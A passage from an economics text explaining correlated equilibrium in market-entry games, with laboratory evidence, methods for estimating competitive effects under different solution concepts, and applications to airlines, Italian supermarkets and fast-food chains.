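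Cason and Sharma (2007) gave people private recommendations in Chicken and found that they obeyed when their opponents were automated players that always obeyed. This suggests that people understand the recommendations well enough, and that they disobey because they doubt other people will obey. The definition of correlated equilibrium assumes away this doubt, since it requires obedience to be best for a player only if everyone else obeys.

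Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that people followed recommendations that implemented a correlated equilibrium with higher total payoffs than the relevant Nash equilibria. When two airlines consider a route with room for one, private recommendations can't raise total profit above that of the best pure equilibrium, so this result gives little reason to expect the airlines to follow them. It gives more reason to expect three firms to follow recommendations in a market with room for two, where, as we saw, private signals can raise the industry's profit from 2 to 7/3.

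Players do not always accept a device that offers higher payoffs, however. In an experiment by Georgalos and colleagues (2020), players could commit in advance to a device that would have paid them more than the game's pure Nash equilibrium, but only a small and shrinking minority did. Most chose freely, and their play came to resemble the pure equilibrium.

People find public signals easier to use. Bone and colleagues (2013) found that players follow recommendations from a public device and coordinate better in a symmetric battle of the sexes than in Chicken. However, a public signal leads only to mixtures of Nash equilibria.

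The clearest example of people playing a correlated equilibrium outside those mixtures comes from Moreno and Wooders (1998). Three players communicated, without a device, before playing a version of matching pennies, in which one player's gain is another's loss. Their average play was a noisy version of a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In a market, competitors would have to discuss their entry plans to coordinate this way, which competition law may forbid.

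### Learning without a mediator

Friedman and colleagues tested whether people can learn a correlated equilibrium without recommendations or communication. They recruited 274 people for 24 online sessions. In each session, people played eight games of 50 rounds, switching partners only between games. Half of the sessions used Chicken, with these payoffs.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
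| **Player 1 dares** | 100, 100 | 600, 200 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 200, 600 | 500, 500 |

A player gains 100 by daring against someone who yields and loses 100 by daring against someone who dares, so the obedience constraints are the same as in an entry game with m = d. Friedman and colleagues hoped to see Aumann's lottery, the correlated equilibrium in which the players never both dare and the other three outcomes are equally likely.

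The screen showed a number next to each action to help players judge their regret. In some sessions, this was the average payoff the action had earned. In others, it was what players would have earned by switching to that action in the rounds when they had chosen their current action. Players with low information saw little else, while those with high information also saw their own payoff table and what their partner did. The next table gives the frequencies in the last 30 rounds of each game, and its final column shows the result of applying the obedience constraints to them.

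| Information and payoffs shown | Both yield | Only player 1 dares | Only player 2 dares | Both dare | Obedience constraints satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, average | 39% | 22% | 27% | 12% | no |
| Low, counterfactual | 7% | 40% | 45% | 7% | yes |
| High, average | 44% | 18% | 16% | 23% | no |
| High, counterfactual | 58% | 12% | 14% | 17% | no |

Only the second row is a correlated equilibrium. It is also a mixture of Nash equilibria, because both players yield exactly as often as both dare. Friedman and colleagues found that most individual pairs in this treatment had settled on one of the two pure equilibria. Simulated players who responded to counterfactual regret settled on a pure equilibrium about 96% of the time.

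Friedman and colleagues judged the first row to be closer to a correlated equilibrium than to any Nash equilibrium. But in that row, when a player yielded, their partner also yielded more often than not, and the player would have gained by daring. This cannot come from averaging across pairs that had each reached a correlated equilibrium, because any average of correlated equilibria is also one.

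In the treatments with high information, many pairs colluded by both yielding. They earn 1,000 in total when both yield, compared with 800 when only one dares, and partners who meet 50 times can punish each other for daring. This kind of collusion wouldn't work on a route with room for one airline, since two airlines that both stay out earn nothing. But collusion could matter in larger markets. For example, three firms in the earlier market with room for two could earn 3 in total instead of 2 by taking turns as a monopolist, although neither solution concept predicts a monopoly in a single round.

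The other half of the sessions used a game with three actions per player, a best-response cycle like that of rock-paper-scissors, and no pure equilibrium. Both players earn nothing in three of the outcomes. These outcomes would occur a third of the time in the only Nash equilibrium, but they occurred between 15% and 22% of the time in the sessions, depending on the treatment. The overall frequencies satisfy the obedience constraints in all four treatments.

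This is better evidence for correlated equilibrium, though averages can satisfy the constraints even if individual pairs do not. Between 20% and 43% of pairs earned payoffs that some correlated equilibrium could produce, compared with the 11% that Friedman and colleagues would expect if payoffs were spread at random. Together, results from the two games suggest that people who react to regret find a pure equilibrium when there is one and they could not earn more by colluding. Correlated equilibrium is most useful for describing play in games without a pure equilibrium, such as the ring, but most entry games have one.

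### Estimating a game from players with no regret

If players have learned to have no regret, an economist can infer their payoffs from their behaviour. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, developed a method for doing this when firms delegate decisions to algorithms. The method assumes only that, in the long run, each firm does at least as well as it would have done by always taking the single action that turned out best. Computer scientists design many learning algorithms to meet this standard, and an algorithm can meet it without any information about its rivals.

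Lomys and Magnolfi proved that firms meet the standard exactly when their long-run frequencies of play approach the set of Bayes coarse correlated equilibria, which extend coarse correlated equilibrium to firms with private information. For entry decisions without private information, coarse and ordinary correlated equilibria are the same, so the play of firms that meet the standard approaches the set of ordinary correlated equilibria.

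The usual statistical methods treat the data as repeated draws from one equilibrium distribution. When firms are learning, the frequencies of play might stay near the set of equilibria without ever settling on one, so Lomys and Magnolfi find all the payoffs that could explain the observed frequencies. They account for firms that may still be learning by using known bounds on how fast the learning algorithms' regret shrinks.

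Lomys and Magnolfi applied the method to prices on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, and estimated that the largest sellers earned average markups of $21 to $51 per device. These sellers set prices often, so it is reasonable to assume that they have little regret left. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend the method mainly for decentralised markets, because algorithms in a market with few firms might learn to collude. Entry fits neither condition well, because firms rarely make entry decisions and the interesting markets often have only two or three firms.

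### Firms that enter once

Rounds with low information lasted four seconds in Friedman and colleagues' experiment, and a bad choice cost a player less than a dollar. A firm that opens a store may spend months on the decision and be unable to recover the cost. Duffy and Hopkins's groups needed nearly 100 rounds to approach a pure equilibrium when players had no feedback on individual rivals. An airline that reconsidered a route every quarter would need almost 25 years to make that many decisions, and its costs, its rivals and the number of passengers would all change during that time.

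Firms also lack some of the feedback that the experimenters gave players. An airline that has never flown a route has to guess what it would have earned there, so it may not know whether to regret staying out.

Large chains and airlines do make similar decisions in hundreds of places, and they may learn from one market what to do in the next. The theorems above do not cover this case, because the game changes each time. Such a firm could learn a general rule, perhaps to avoid towns where a particular rival already has a warehouse. The result in each town is a Nash equilibrium if its rivals can predict how it will apply the rule, and may be one of the other correlated equilibria if they cannot. The laboratory experiments did not test this, because players faced either the same market every time or markets that differed only in capacity.

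A firm that enters only one market has no history to learn from, so its closest counterpart in the laboratory is a player in the first round. Friedman and colleagues excluded the first 20 rounds of every game from their main results because they wanted to study the behavior that learning eventually leads to.

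## Estimating firms' profits under each solution concept

Economists can usually see which firms entered which markets, but not what the firms earned there. To estimate how much one airline's entry lowers another's profits, they look for profits that would explain the firms' choices. The same data can be consistent with only one size of this effect under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, but with anything from that size to about three times as large under correlated equilibrium.

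### What entry data reveal

As before, airline i earns εᵢ on a route if it flies alone and εᵢ − δᵢ if it has a rival. An economist wants to estimate the competitive effects δ₁ and δ₂. The economist knows that ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, but can't observe their values on any route. The data cover so many routes that sampling error is negligible. On 25% of the routes neither airline flies, on 36% only airline 1 flies, on another 36% only airline 2 flies, and on the remaining 3% both fly.

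Suppose the airlines play pure-strategy Nash equilibria. Both then fly a route only if each makes money against the other, so

(1 − Φ(δ₁))(1 − Φ(δ₂)) = 0.03.

If the two effects are equal, each must be 0.94. If they can differ, many pairs satisfy this equation, and the other frequencies rule out only some of them. Many remain because the economist doesn't know which airline gets the routes in the multiplicity region. At one extreme, airline 2 gets all of them. Airline 1 then flies alone only where it would enter whatever airline 2 did or where airline 2 would lose money even alone. For this to happen on 36% of routes, competition must hurt airline 1 little, which gives δ₁ = 0.58 and δ₂ = 1.24. At the other extreme, airline 1 gets all of these routes and the two values swap. Every point on the curve between these extremes also fits the data.

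The curve is the identified set, the set of all parameter values consistent with the data and the model's assumptions. Collecting more data would not shrink it, because the economist already knows the frequencies exactly. A selection rule would pick out one point. The data fit the following two rules equally well, but an economist who assumed that airline 2 always moves first would report 0.58 and 1.24, while one who assumed a coin toss would report 0.94 for both.

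### Estimating bounds without a selection rule

Ciliberto and Tamer developed a practical way to find such a set when there are more firms and profits depend on many variables. To estimate profits from the bounds described earlier, they guess values for the profit parameters and simulate the unobserved part of each firm's profit many times. For each simulated market, a computer checks which lists of entrants are pure equilibria. Each equilibrium list adds to the upper bound for that outcome, and also to the lower bound if it is the only pure equilibrium. The guess belongs to the identified set if every observed frequency lies between its two bounds, with some allowance for sampling error.

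Ciliberto and Tamer used data on 2,742 US airline markets from the second quarter of 2001. They treated American, Delta, United and Southwest as separate players and grouped the other carriers into two more players, medium-sized airlines and small low-cost ones. Six players give 64 possible lists of entrants, few enough to check one by one. Their model lets each player affect each of the others differently, so a simulated market could have no pure equilibrium, as in the ring. They report that this never happened in their application, which is some evidence that such cases are rare among airlines.

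They also used the estimates to study the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted competition in markets out of Dallas Love airport. They found that repealing it would increase the number of markets served from the airport.

The method can sometimes give a single answer. Suppose a variable such as an airline's presence at an airport affects only that airline's own profit, and varies so widely that the airline is certain to stay out of some routes and certain to enter others. Where the airline stays out, its rival faces no strategic problem, so the rival's choices reveal its profits from flying alone. Where the airline enters, the rival's choices reveal its profits under competition. Real data rarely vary this much, but Ciliberto and Tamer note that less extreme variation also helps to narrow the set of possible answers.

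### Allowing the firms' choices to be correlated

Now suppose the economist in the example assumes only correlated equilibrium and, for simplicity, that δ₁ = δ₂ = δ. If two airlines serve a route, the economist can no longer conclude that both make money there, because each may have received a signal that made the other's entry seem unlikely.

The smallest possible δ is still 0.94, because with a smaller effect more than 3% of routes would have room for both airlines. The largest is about 2.95. At that value almost no route has room for two, and nearly all the duopolies come from routes in the multiplicity region where signals led both airlines to enter. Beyond it, even the correlated equilibrium with the most duopolies would produce fewer than 3%. So the identified set runs from 0.94 to 2.95. (Allowing mixed-strategy Nash equilibria instead would not widen the original estimate at all. They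 would leave some profitable routes empty, while in these data the empty routes are exactly the 25% on which neither airline could make money.)

Suppose a rival's presence lowers an airline's profit by 2 standard deviations. An economist who assumes pure-strategy Nash equilibrium will estimate the effect at 0.94, less than half its true size, even though the estimated model fits all four outcome frequencies perfectly. An economist who assumes correlated equilibrium will get a range that contains the true effect but is too wide to distinguish 1 standard deviation from 3.

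Wang and Graham describe this trade-off in general terms. If firms play Nash equilibria, assuming correlated equilibrium only makes estimates less precise, but estimates that assume Nash equilibrium generally converge to wrong values when firms play other correlated equilibria.

### Yang's method and Wang and Graham's

*Correlated Equilibrium and the Estimation of Static Discrete Games with Complete Information* (Yang, 2006) was the first paper to estimate entry games using correlated equilibrium, though Yang was interested mainly in Nash equilibrium. The set of correlated equilibria contains every Nash equilibrium, including the mixed ones that other methods often left out. Yang's method first estimates how often each outcome occurs, then looks for the profit parameters that minimise the average distance between these frequencies and the set of correlated equilibria. Since the obedience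 constraints are linear, this requires only a series of linear programs. An economist who believes that firms play Nash equilibria can use the method without computing any of them, but it keeps some parameter values that assuming Nash equilibrium would rule out.

Wang and Graham instead assume that firms play a correlated equilibrium. For each simulated market, they use the linear programs described earlier to find the lowest and highest probability of each outcome. They average these over the simulated markets to get a lower and an upper bound on each outcome's probability, and use the bounds in the same way as Ciliberto and Tamer use theirs.

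Solving these programs again for every guess at the parameters would be slow. Wang and Graham avoid this by noticing that the equilibria depend on the parameters only through the profits. They simulate a large number of profit tables once, solve the programs for each, and keep the results. When the guess changes, they only reweight the tables according to how likely those profits are under the new guess.

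A simulation tested the method on an entry game with two firms and no observed market characteristics. The true average effect of a rival's entry on profit was −0.5 for the first firm and −1 for the second. With 500 markets, the interval estimates were [−2.31, 0.96] and [−2.83, 0.40]. Both intervals contain the true value, but they also contain zero and positive numbers, so they do not show whether competition hurts the firms. Doubling the number of markets to 1,000 barely narrowed the intervals, to [−2.28, 0.94] and [−2.82, 0.38], which suggests that their width comes mostly from the model rather than from a lack of data.

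The simulation was a hard test, though. In the airline example, a rival lowers profit by the same amount δ on every route. In Wang and Graham's game, each firm has one random profit for being alone in the market and a separate, unrelated one for having a rival. With the true parameters, the rival's entry raises the first firm's profit in about 36% of markets and the second firm's in about 24%. The sign of the average effect is harder to recover when the sign varies so much between markets. The lack of market characteristics made it harder still, because the economist could not identify any markets in which one firm's choice was settled.

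The intervals are also outer bounds, so they may include parameter values that the model and data together rule out. Wang and Graham check each outcome's frequency separately, and a set of frequencies can pass every check without being a correlated equilibrium. For example, suppose that on identical routes with m = d = 1, a third of the routes are empty, a third have two airlines, and each airline serves a sixth alone. All four frequencies are within their own limits but, as we saw, empty routes and routes with two airlines cannot both be this common.

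### Checking all the outcomes together

Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, showed how to find the sharp identified set, which is the smallest set of parameter values that the assumptions justify. Their test assigns each outcome any score, positive or negative, and computes the average score in the data. For the parameter values being tested, it then finds the equilibrium with the highest expected score in every possible market and averages these highest scores over all markets. If the average in the data is higher, the parameter values are wrong. The sharp identified set contains the parameter values that no choice of scores rules out.

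In the example with m = d = 1, we can score "neither enters" and "both enter" as 1 and the other outcomes as 0. The average score is 2/3 in the data but at most 1/2 in any correlated equilibrium, so the test rejects the parameters that the separate checks accepted. Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds amount to using only scores that are nonzero for a single outcome.

Standard software can quickly find the largest gap between the data's score and the highest score that the model allows, because this gap is a concave function of the scores assigned to the outcomes. The economist therefore does not have to try all of the infinitely many ways to score them, but still has to find the equilibria of each simulated market. This limits the method to games with a few firms under Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies. Under correlated equilibrium, the economist only has to solve another linear program to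 find the highest score in each market.

Beresteanu and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with two firms, and did the same for other solution concepts in the paper's supplemental material. The table shows one simulation with Nash equilibrium, including mixed strategies, and one with correlated equilibrium. The effects are the amounts a rival's entry adds to each firm's profit.

| Solution concept | Firm | True effect | Checking outcomes separately | Checking all together |
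|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, mixed strategies allowed | 1 | −1.0 | −3.22 to −0.28 | −2.21 to −0.30 |
| Nash, mixed strategies allowed | 2 | −1.3 | −3.22 to −1.15 | −2.32 to −1.16 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 1 | −1.15 | −4.475 to −0.585 | −4.125 to −0.595 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 2 | −1.40 | −4.585 to −0.725 | −4.425 to −0.735 |

The two simulations used different true effects and different selection rules, so the Nash rows do not fairly measure how much narrower Nash estimates would be on the same data. The intervals also cannot show the sign of the effects, because Beresteanu and colleagues considered only values between −5 and 0.

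It is fairer to compare the table's last two columns. In the Nash simulation, checking all the outcomes together cut the area of the identified set by 64%. This was one of the better cases among 360 simulations, where the reduction ranged from 20% to 97%, with 57% in the middle case reported. Under correlated equilibrium the area fell by only about a sixth, probably in part because Nash equilibrium links the outcomes more tightly. On routes with m = d = 1, for instance, any mixture of Nash equilibria has as many empty routes as routes with two airlines. Checking the outcomes separately ignores this link, which correlated equilibrium lacks, so checking them together makes a bigger difference under Nash equilibrium.

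So outer bounds are probably not the main reason Wang and Graham's intervals are wide. In the example closest to their game, the sharp intervals are nearly as wide as the outer ones, though their game is different enough that we can't be sure.

With pure strategies and two firms, checking each outcome's probability separately gives the sharp set, but this isn't true with more firms. Beresteanu and colleagues simulated a game with four firms of two types and found intervals about 63% as wide as those from Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds. This took little extra computing because only 26 of the 512 possible inequalities mattered.

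### When firms do not know each other's profits

All of these methods assume the firms know everything about each other's profits. If they don't, two airlines may both enter a route with room for only one simply because neither knew how profitable the route was for the other.

*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) uses a simple game to show how much assumptions about what firms know can matter. Each firm's profit from entering alone is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, and a rival lowers it by 0.5. If the firms know each other's profits, both enter only when each would earn more than 0.5 alone, which happens 6.25% of the time. If each knows only its own profit, there is an equilibrium in which a firm enters whenever it would earn more than 0.2 alone. Each firm then enters 40% of the time, and both enter 16% of the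 time. An economist who saw both firms enter 16% of the time and assumed that they knew each other's profits would conclude that a rival lowers profit by only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Few economists know what one supermarket chain knows about another's costs. Bayes correlated equilibrium, which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris introduced, lets them leave the question open. It is a joint probability distribution over the firms' profits and their actions that satisfies two conditions. The profits must follow the distribution that the firms take as their common prior. And a firm that knows only its own profit and its own recommendation must have no reason to disobey. If εᵢ is the part of firm i's profit that only it is sure to know, and yᵢ is its recommended action, the condition for obedience is that

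E[πᵢ(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ, εᵢ) | yᵢ, εᵢ] ≥ E[πᵢ(bᵢ, y₋ᵢ, εᵢ) | yᵢ, εᵢ]

for every alternative action bᵢ. In the simple game, a firm obeys "enter" if it puts the chance of meeting its rival at no more than 2εᵢ, and obeys "stay out" if it puts the chance at no less than 2εᵢ.

The mediator in this definition may know every firm's profits, so a firm can learn about its rivals' profits as well as their plans from its recommendation. The averaging argument that turned ratings into recommendations earlier also applies to any information that firms might have about each other, from none to everything, so each case is equivalent to some set of recommendations. Magnolfi and Roncoroni used this to prove that the identified set under Bayes correlated equilibrium contains exactly the parameters for which some equilibrium, under some information, could explain the data. The result requires only that each firm knows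 at least its own profit and that the firms share a prior.

Because this assumption is so weak, the identified sets in the simple game are large relative to the range of effects considered. Differences between markets narrow them a great deal, as they do for Ciliberto and Tamer. When Magnolfi and Roncoroni let a characteristic that affects only one firm take the values −3, 0 and 3 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the intervals for the competitive effects became five to seven times narrower.

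### Italian supermarkets

Magnolfi and Roncoroni applied the method to 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013. They asked whether large shopping malls, which contain big grocery stores, keep ordinary supermarkets away. The players were three groups of chains: cooperatives such as Coop, independent Italian groups such as Esselunga, and the French multinationals Auchan and Carrefour.

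With weak assumptions on information, the estimates were consistent with malls having no effect on any of the three supermarket groups. Under the assumption that the chains know each other's profits, malls had a negative estimated effect on two of the three. Complete information also ruled out the strongest competitive effects between the groups, which Bayes correlated equilibrium did not. The simple game would lead us to expect a difference in this direction.

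The difference mattered for policy. Eight small markets had a mall and no other supermarket. The model with complete information predicted that removing the malls would substantially raise the upper bound on the probability that at least two of the groups would enter. Under the weaker assumptions, removing them might or might not increase competition.

The complete-information estimates also assumed pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, so they differ from the robust estimates in their assumptions about both what firms know and how firms play. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference in results to information alone. In theory, the identified set under the stronger assumptions should lie inside the set under the weaker ones, but the estimated sets were not nested this way. Magnolfi and Roncoroni say this could be due to sampling error or to the stronger assumptions being false.

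They also estimated a version in which each chain knows only its own profit, and found that competitors had almost no effect, or even a positive effect, on each other. That is hard to believe for supermarkets, and they suspect that this version's assumptions do not fit the data.

### McDonald's, Burger King and coffee shops

Koh found a way to narrow the estimates without assuming much more about information. The method builds on the stable outcomes described earlier, since McDonald's and Burger King can see each other's restaurants. In a Bayes stable equilibrium, the mediator publicly announces all the entrants, and no firm wants to deviate given that list and its own private information. This is stricter than Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which each firm hears only its own recommended action.

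If firms know everything about each other's profits, Bayes stable equilibrium reduces to pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, and Bayes correlated equilibrium reduces to ordinary correlated equilibrium. Koh estimated the burger chains' profits under both Bayes concepts, making the same assumptions about information. The identified set under Bayes stable equilibrium had at most 5% of the volume of the set under Bayes correlated equilibrium.

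That figure may make the difference look larger than it is. Koh measures volume by multiplying together the lengths of the intervals for all the parameters, so a small reduction in each interval can greatly reduce the volume. In a model with ten parameters, for example, intervals 74% as long would reduce the volume to 5%. Still, the figure is one of the few direct measurements, using real firms, of how much precision an economist gives up by letting private signals influence entry.

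The estimates also depended on what Koh assumed the chains know. Under some popular assumptions, no parameter values fit the data. With no assumption, the identified set was too large to be useful. Koh got informative estimates by assuming that McDonald's has accurate information about the unobserved part of its own profits while Burger King may have none, which seems plausible because McDonald's is a market leader known for its research.

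Koh has since extended the work on unknown information to firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter or exit a market. The paper, revised in October 2025, studies Starbucks and Dunkin' using a dynamic version of Bayes correlated equilibrium. This version is harder to compute because a chain's gain from opening a shop today depends on how both chains will behave later, which makes the obedience constraints nonlinear.

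### Can data tell the solution concepts apart?

In the example with 3% duopolies, economists can't use the data to choose between the concepts. Pure-strategy equilibrium with an effect of 0.94 and correlated equilibrium with an effect of 2 lead to the same four frequencies, so no amount of data on the same kind of routes will distinguish them.

Sometimes the data do rule out pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. In the correlated-equilibrium simulation by Beresteanu and colleagues, about 26.6% of markets are empty. Under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, exactly 25% would be empty whatever the competitive effects, as in the airline example. But ruling it out this way requires knowing the distribution of profits. An economist who also had to estimate average profits could explain the extra empty markets with a slightly lower estimate.

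Wang and Graham proposed a formal test that measures how far the observed distribution of outcomes is from the closest distribution each concept allows, and checks whether the two distances differ by more than chance would explain. The test can favor Nash equilibrium, but only because of sampling error, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. It is useful mainly for rejecting Nash equilibrium. When it finds no difference, the firms may be playing Nash equilibria, or the Nash model may fit equally well with the wrong parameters, as in the example.

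The economist can estimate the competitive effect from markets where both concepts make the same prediction. Kashaev and Salcedo, in *Discerning Solution Concepts for Discrete Games*, give conditions under which an economist can in principle tell from data whether firms play Nash equilibria. A simple case shows how differences between markets can help. Suppose airline 2 has a hub on some of the routes and is certain to enter them. Under both concepts, airline 1 then enters only if it can make money against airline 2. It will enter about 17% of these routes if the competitive effect is 0.94, and about 2% if the effect is 2. Once the economist knows from these routes that the effect is 2, the duopolies on 3% of the other routes are strong evidence against pure equilibrium, which predicts only 0.05%.

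This argument assumes that the competitive effect is the same on both kinds of route. But Ciliberto and Tamer's estimates suggest that a hub may well make airline 2 a tougher competitor, which would make the comparison misleading. An ideal variable would change whether airline 2 enters without changing how much its entry hurts airline 1.

Tests of pure equilibrium usually depend on a formula for profits too, so a rejection might only mean that the formula is wrong. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai developed a test that needs neither a formula nor a known distribution for the unobserved part of profits. They assume that firms' best responses move in a known direction, for example that a rival's entry never makes a firm more willing to enter. If the data fail the test, either firms do not play pure equilibria or this assumption is false.

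Bajari, Hong and Ryan's 2010 study of highway contractors in California gives some evidence from real firms. They computed all the Nash equilibria of each bidding game, including the mixed ones, and estimated that an equilibrium was more likely to be played if it had higher joint profits or was in mixed strategies.

That is awkward for economists who leave out mixed strategies, but it isn't evidence for correlated equilibrium in particular. The model allowed only Nash equilibria, so if too many or too few contractors bid on a project, mixed strategies were the natural explanation. Private signals could have produced the same pattern, and the study could not have detected them. We would also expect such mistakes to show up in data on highway contracts, because a contractor that failed to bid on a project cannot bid once the contract is awarded.

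## Predicted airline entry under both solution concepts

Economists usually estimate firms' profits to predict outcomes, such as how many routes would lose service if a group of airlines stopped flying. Kline and Tamer made such predictions for American air routes under both correlated equilibrium and pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The predicted ranges were wide but almost the same under both concepts.

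### Two groups of airlines

The data cover domestic US routes in the fourth quarter of 2023. A market is a pair of airports, whether or not passengers change planes on the way. Kline and Tamer divided the airlines into two groups and treated each as a single player. One group is the low-cost carriers, such as Southwest, JetBlue, Spirit and Frontier. The other is all remaining airlines, such as Delta and United, which we call the traditional airlines.

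In the model, a group's profit depends on market size and on the group's presence at the two airports, meaning the share of each airport's destinations that the group serves. The model uses only whether a market is above or below the median on each variable. The predictions are for markets between the 25th and 50th percentiles of size among those involving the 100 busiest airports. In the data, 16.1% of these markets are served by neither group and 39.4% by both.

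Kline and Tamer estimated the profit parameters by assuming the existing data came from pure-strategy equilibria. They changed the solution concept only for the predictions.

### How a prediction becomes an interval

For given parameter values, a computer can simulate the two groups' profits in many markets. In each market, the solution concept allows a range of values for a quantity such as the probability that nobody enters. Kline and Tamer average the lowest values across the markets, and do the same for the highest. They repeat this for every parameter value in the identified set and report the lowest and highest averages they find.

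Suppose parameter values A and B fit the existing data equally well but imply different outcomes under a new policy. Under A, half the routes would have m = d = 1 and the other half would have room for both airlines. Under B, 30% of routes would be unprofitable for any airline, 20% would have m = d = 1, and 50% would have room for both. The table shows the predicted share of empty routes.

| | Pure-strategy Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium |
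|---|---|---|
| **Parameter value A** | 0% | 0% to 16.7% |
| **Parameter value B** | 30% | 30% to 36.7% |
| **Reported interval** | 0% to 30% | 0% to 36.7% |

Most of the width of both intervals comes from not knowing whether A or B is right.

The identified set is an estimate, so Kline and Tamer draw many versions of it that are plausible given the data and report the average lower and upper ends. They also report a second interval that contains the results from 95% of the draws. This interval is usually only slightly wider than the first, which suggests that sampling error matters little here.

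The whole set of predictions took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

### What the model predicts

Kline and Tamer considered five cases. One changes nothing, two each remove one group, and two each make entry more profitable for one group, as a subsidy would. The subsidy equals the most that a larger market could add to profits, according to the estimates. These are the predictions under correlated equilibrium.

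| Case | Neither group serves the market | Exactly one does | Both do | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changes** | 6.2–25.9% | 32.0–57.0% | 27.0–52.4% | 1.05–1.43 |
| **No traditional airlines** | 23.6–64.0% | 36.0–76.4% | 0% | 0.36–0.76 |
| **No low-cost carriers** | 9.3–34.7% | 65.3–90.7% | 0% | 0.65–0.91 |
| **Low-cost carriers subsidised** | 3.0–17.4% | 20.2–48.1% | 40.0–71.4% | 1.25–1.66 |
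| **Traditional airlines subsidised** | 1.4–12.1% | 36.6–61.9% | 32.8–57.8% | 1.24–1.55 |
| **Observed in the data** | 16.1% | 44.5% | 39.4% | 1.23 |

Even with nothing changed, the model can only place the share of unserved markets somewhere in a range of about 20 percentage points.

Without the traditional airlines, the predicted share of markets with no service is at least 23.6%, compared with the 16.1% observed. Without the low-cost carriers, the share could be higher or lower than observed. Kline and Tamer suggest that traditional airlines would take over many of the markets that low-cost carriers left, while low-cost carriers may be unable to do the same if traditional airlines left.

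Subsidising the traditional airlines would reduce the share of unserved markets to 12.1% at most, while subsidising the low-cost carriers might leave that share about where it is. With their subsidy, however, the low-cost carriers would serve at least 58.1% of markets, compared with 43.5% in the data. Many of these would be markets that traditional airlines already serve. The share of markets with only traditional airlines would fall from 40.5% to between 6.7% and 30.7%.

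A government that wants to connect small cities would therefore seem to do better by subsidising the traditional airlines. But the scale of profits cannot be estimated from the data, so the comparison does not give either subsidy's dollar value or show which would be cheaper.

For the same reason, Kline and Tamer report profits only in relative terms. They scale each group's profits so that the most it could earn on average without the other group is 1. With both groups in the game, the traditional airlines could earn up to 0.95 on average and the low-cost carriers up to 0.79, which is some evidence that competition hurts the low-cost carriers more.

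Low-cost carriers would earn a profit of at least 0.5 in 17.8% to 48.0% of markets with nothing changed, and in 19.8% to 60.3% without the traditional airlines. The lower end of each range is the share of markets where that profit must occur, and the upper end is the share where it could. The share of markets where low-cost carriers earn at least 1.5 changes less, from 1.6% to 23.0% with nothing changed to 2.2% to 28.2% without the traditional airlines. Removing the traditional airlines would therefore mostly help low-cost carriers in markets where they earn little now.

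### Why the two concepts agree so closely

Kline and Tamer repeated the calculations under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium and found results that were "basically the same", up to one decimal place. The paper gives percentages to one decimal place, so the differences are apparently around a tenth of a percentage point. The paper does not explain the agreement, so the explanation below is inferred from the theory and the reported intervals.

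Much of the agreement is automatic because the two cases that remove a group leave only one player. That player enters if entry is profitable, and it has no rival whose action a signal could help it predict. Each parameter value therefore gives a single prediction under either concept, but uncertainty about the parameters can still make the range of predictions wide. Without the traditional airlines, the interval for unserved markets is about 40 percentage points wide.

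In the other three cases, as with the two airlines earlier, both concepts allow the same range of probabilities that a particular group enters and that it enters alone, and the same range for its expected profit. In a market in the multiplicity region, for example, the low-cost carriers' expected profit can be anything from 0 to what they would earn alone. The concepts can differ only in their predictions about the number of entrants or combined profit, and often at only one end of the interval. For instance, correlated equilibrium can raise the highest predicted share of unserved markets but cannot reduce the lowest, because pure equilibria never leave a market in the region empty.

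Excluding the counts of markets by profit level, Kline and Tamer report intervals for eleven probabilities and averages in each of the five cases, for a total of 110 endpoints. Only 18 of these could differ between the two solution concepts, six in each of the three two-player cases. The six are the highest share of markets with no service, the lowest share with exactly one group, the highest share with both groups, the lowest and highest average number of groups, and the lowest combined profit.

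Some of those 18 ends are important. For example, the conclusion that subsidising the traditional airlines would leave fewer markets unserved depends on the upper end of 12.1%, which private signals could have raised above 16.1%.

With two players, every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of a market has the same number of entrants, so this solution concept predicts a single share of unserved markets for each parameter value. The width of its interval for that share can therefore come only from uncertainty about the parameters. The interval under correlated equilibrium is almost the same, so nearly all of its width must also come from that uncertainty.

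(It is odd that the interval is so wide with nothing changed. A parameter value that reproduced the observed frequencies in these markets exactly would predict exactly 16.1% under pure equilibrium. The estimated set must therefore include values that fit these markets only loosely.)

Because the two solution concepts give nearly the same upper end for the share of unserved markets, private signals must add almost nothing to that share at the parameter values that give the upper end under pure-strategy equilibrium. If signals could add five percentage points at those values, the upper end under correlated equilibrium would be at least five points higher. The simplest explanation is that very few markets are in the multiplicity region at those values, since the share of markets in that region limits how much signals can add. By the rough rule from the two-firm section, signals add about 0.29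 percentage points for each percentage point of markets in the region, so a gap of a tenth of a point between the upper ends would mean that about a third of 1% of markets are in it.

The region could be that small if competition barely affects one of the groups, which is consistent with the finding that traditional airlines might earn 95% of what they could without low-cost carriers. A weak effect would also explain why the two solution concepts agree on the highest share of markets with both groups, since that share is largest when competition does little harm.

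An invented example in the same paper shows that the concepts can agree less well. In this example, a rival's entry lowers a firm's profit by 1, and profits vary little between markets. As the firms' baseline profit rises, the lowest probability that at least one of them enters falls for a while, reaching a low point at a baseline profit of around 0.2. Kline and Tamer attribute such dips to higher profits also making the rival more likely to enter. If each firm would earn 0.2 alone and lose 0.8 with a rival, a correlated equilibrium can leave the market empty two-thirds of the time, while a pure equilibrium never leaves it empty.

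### How far the agreement extends

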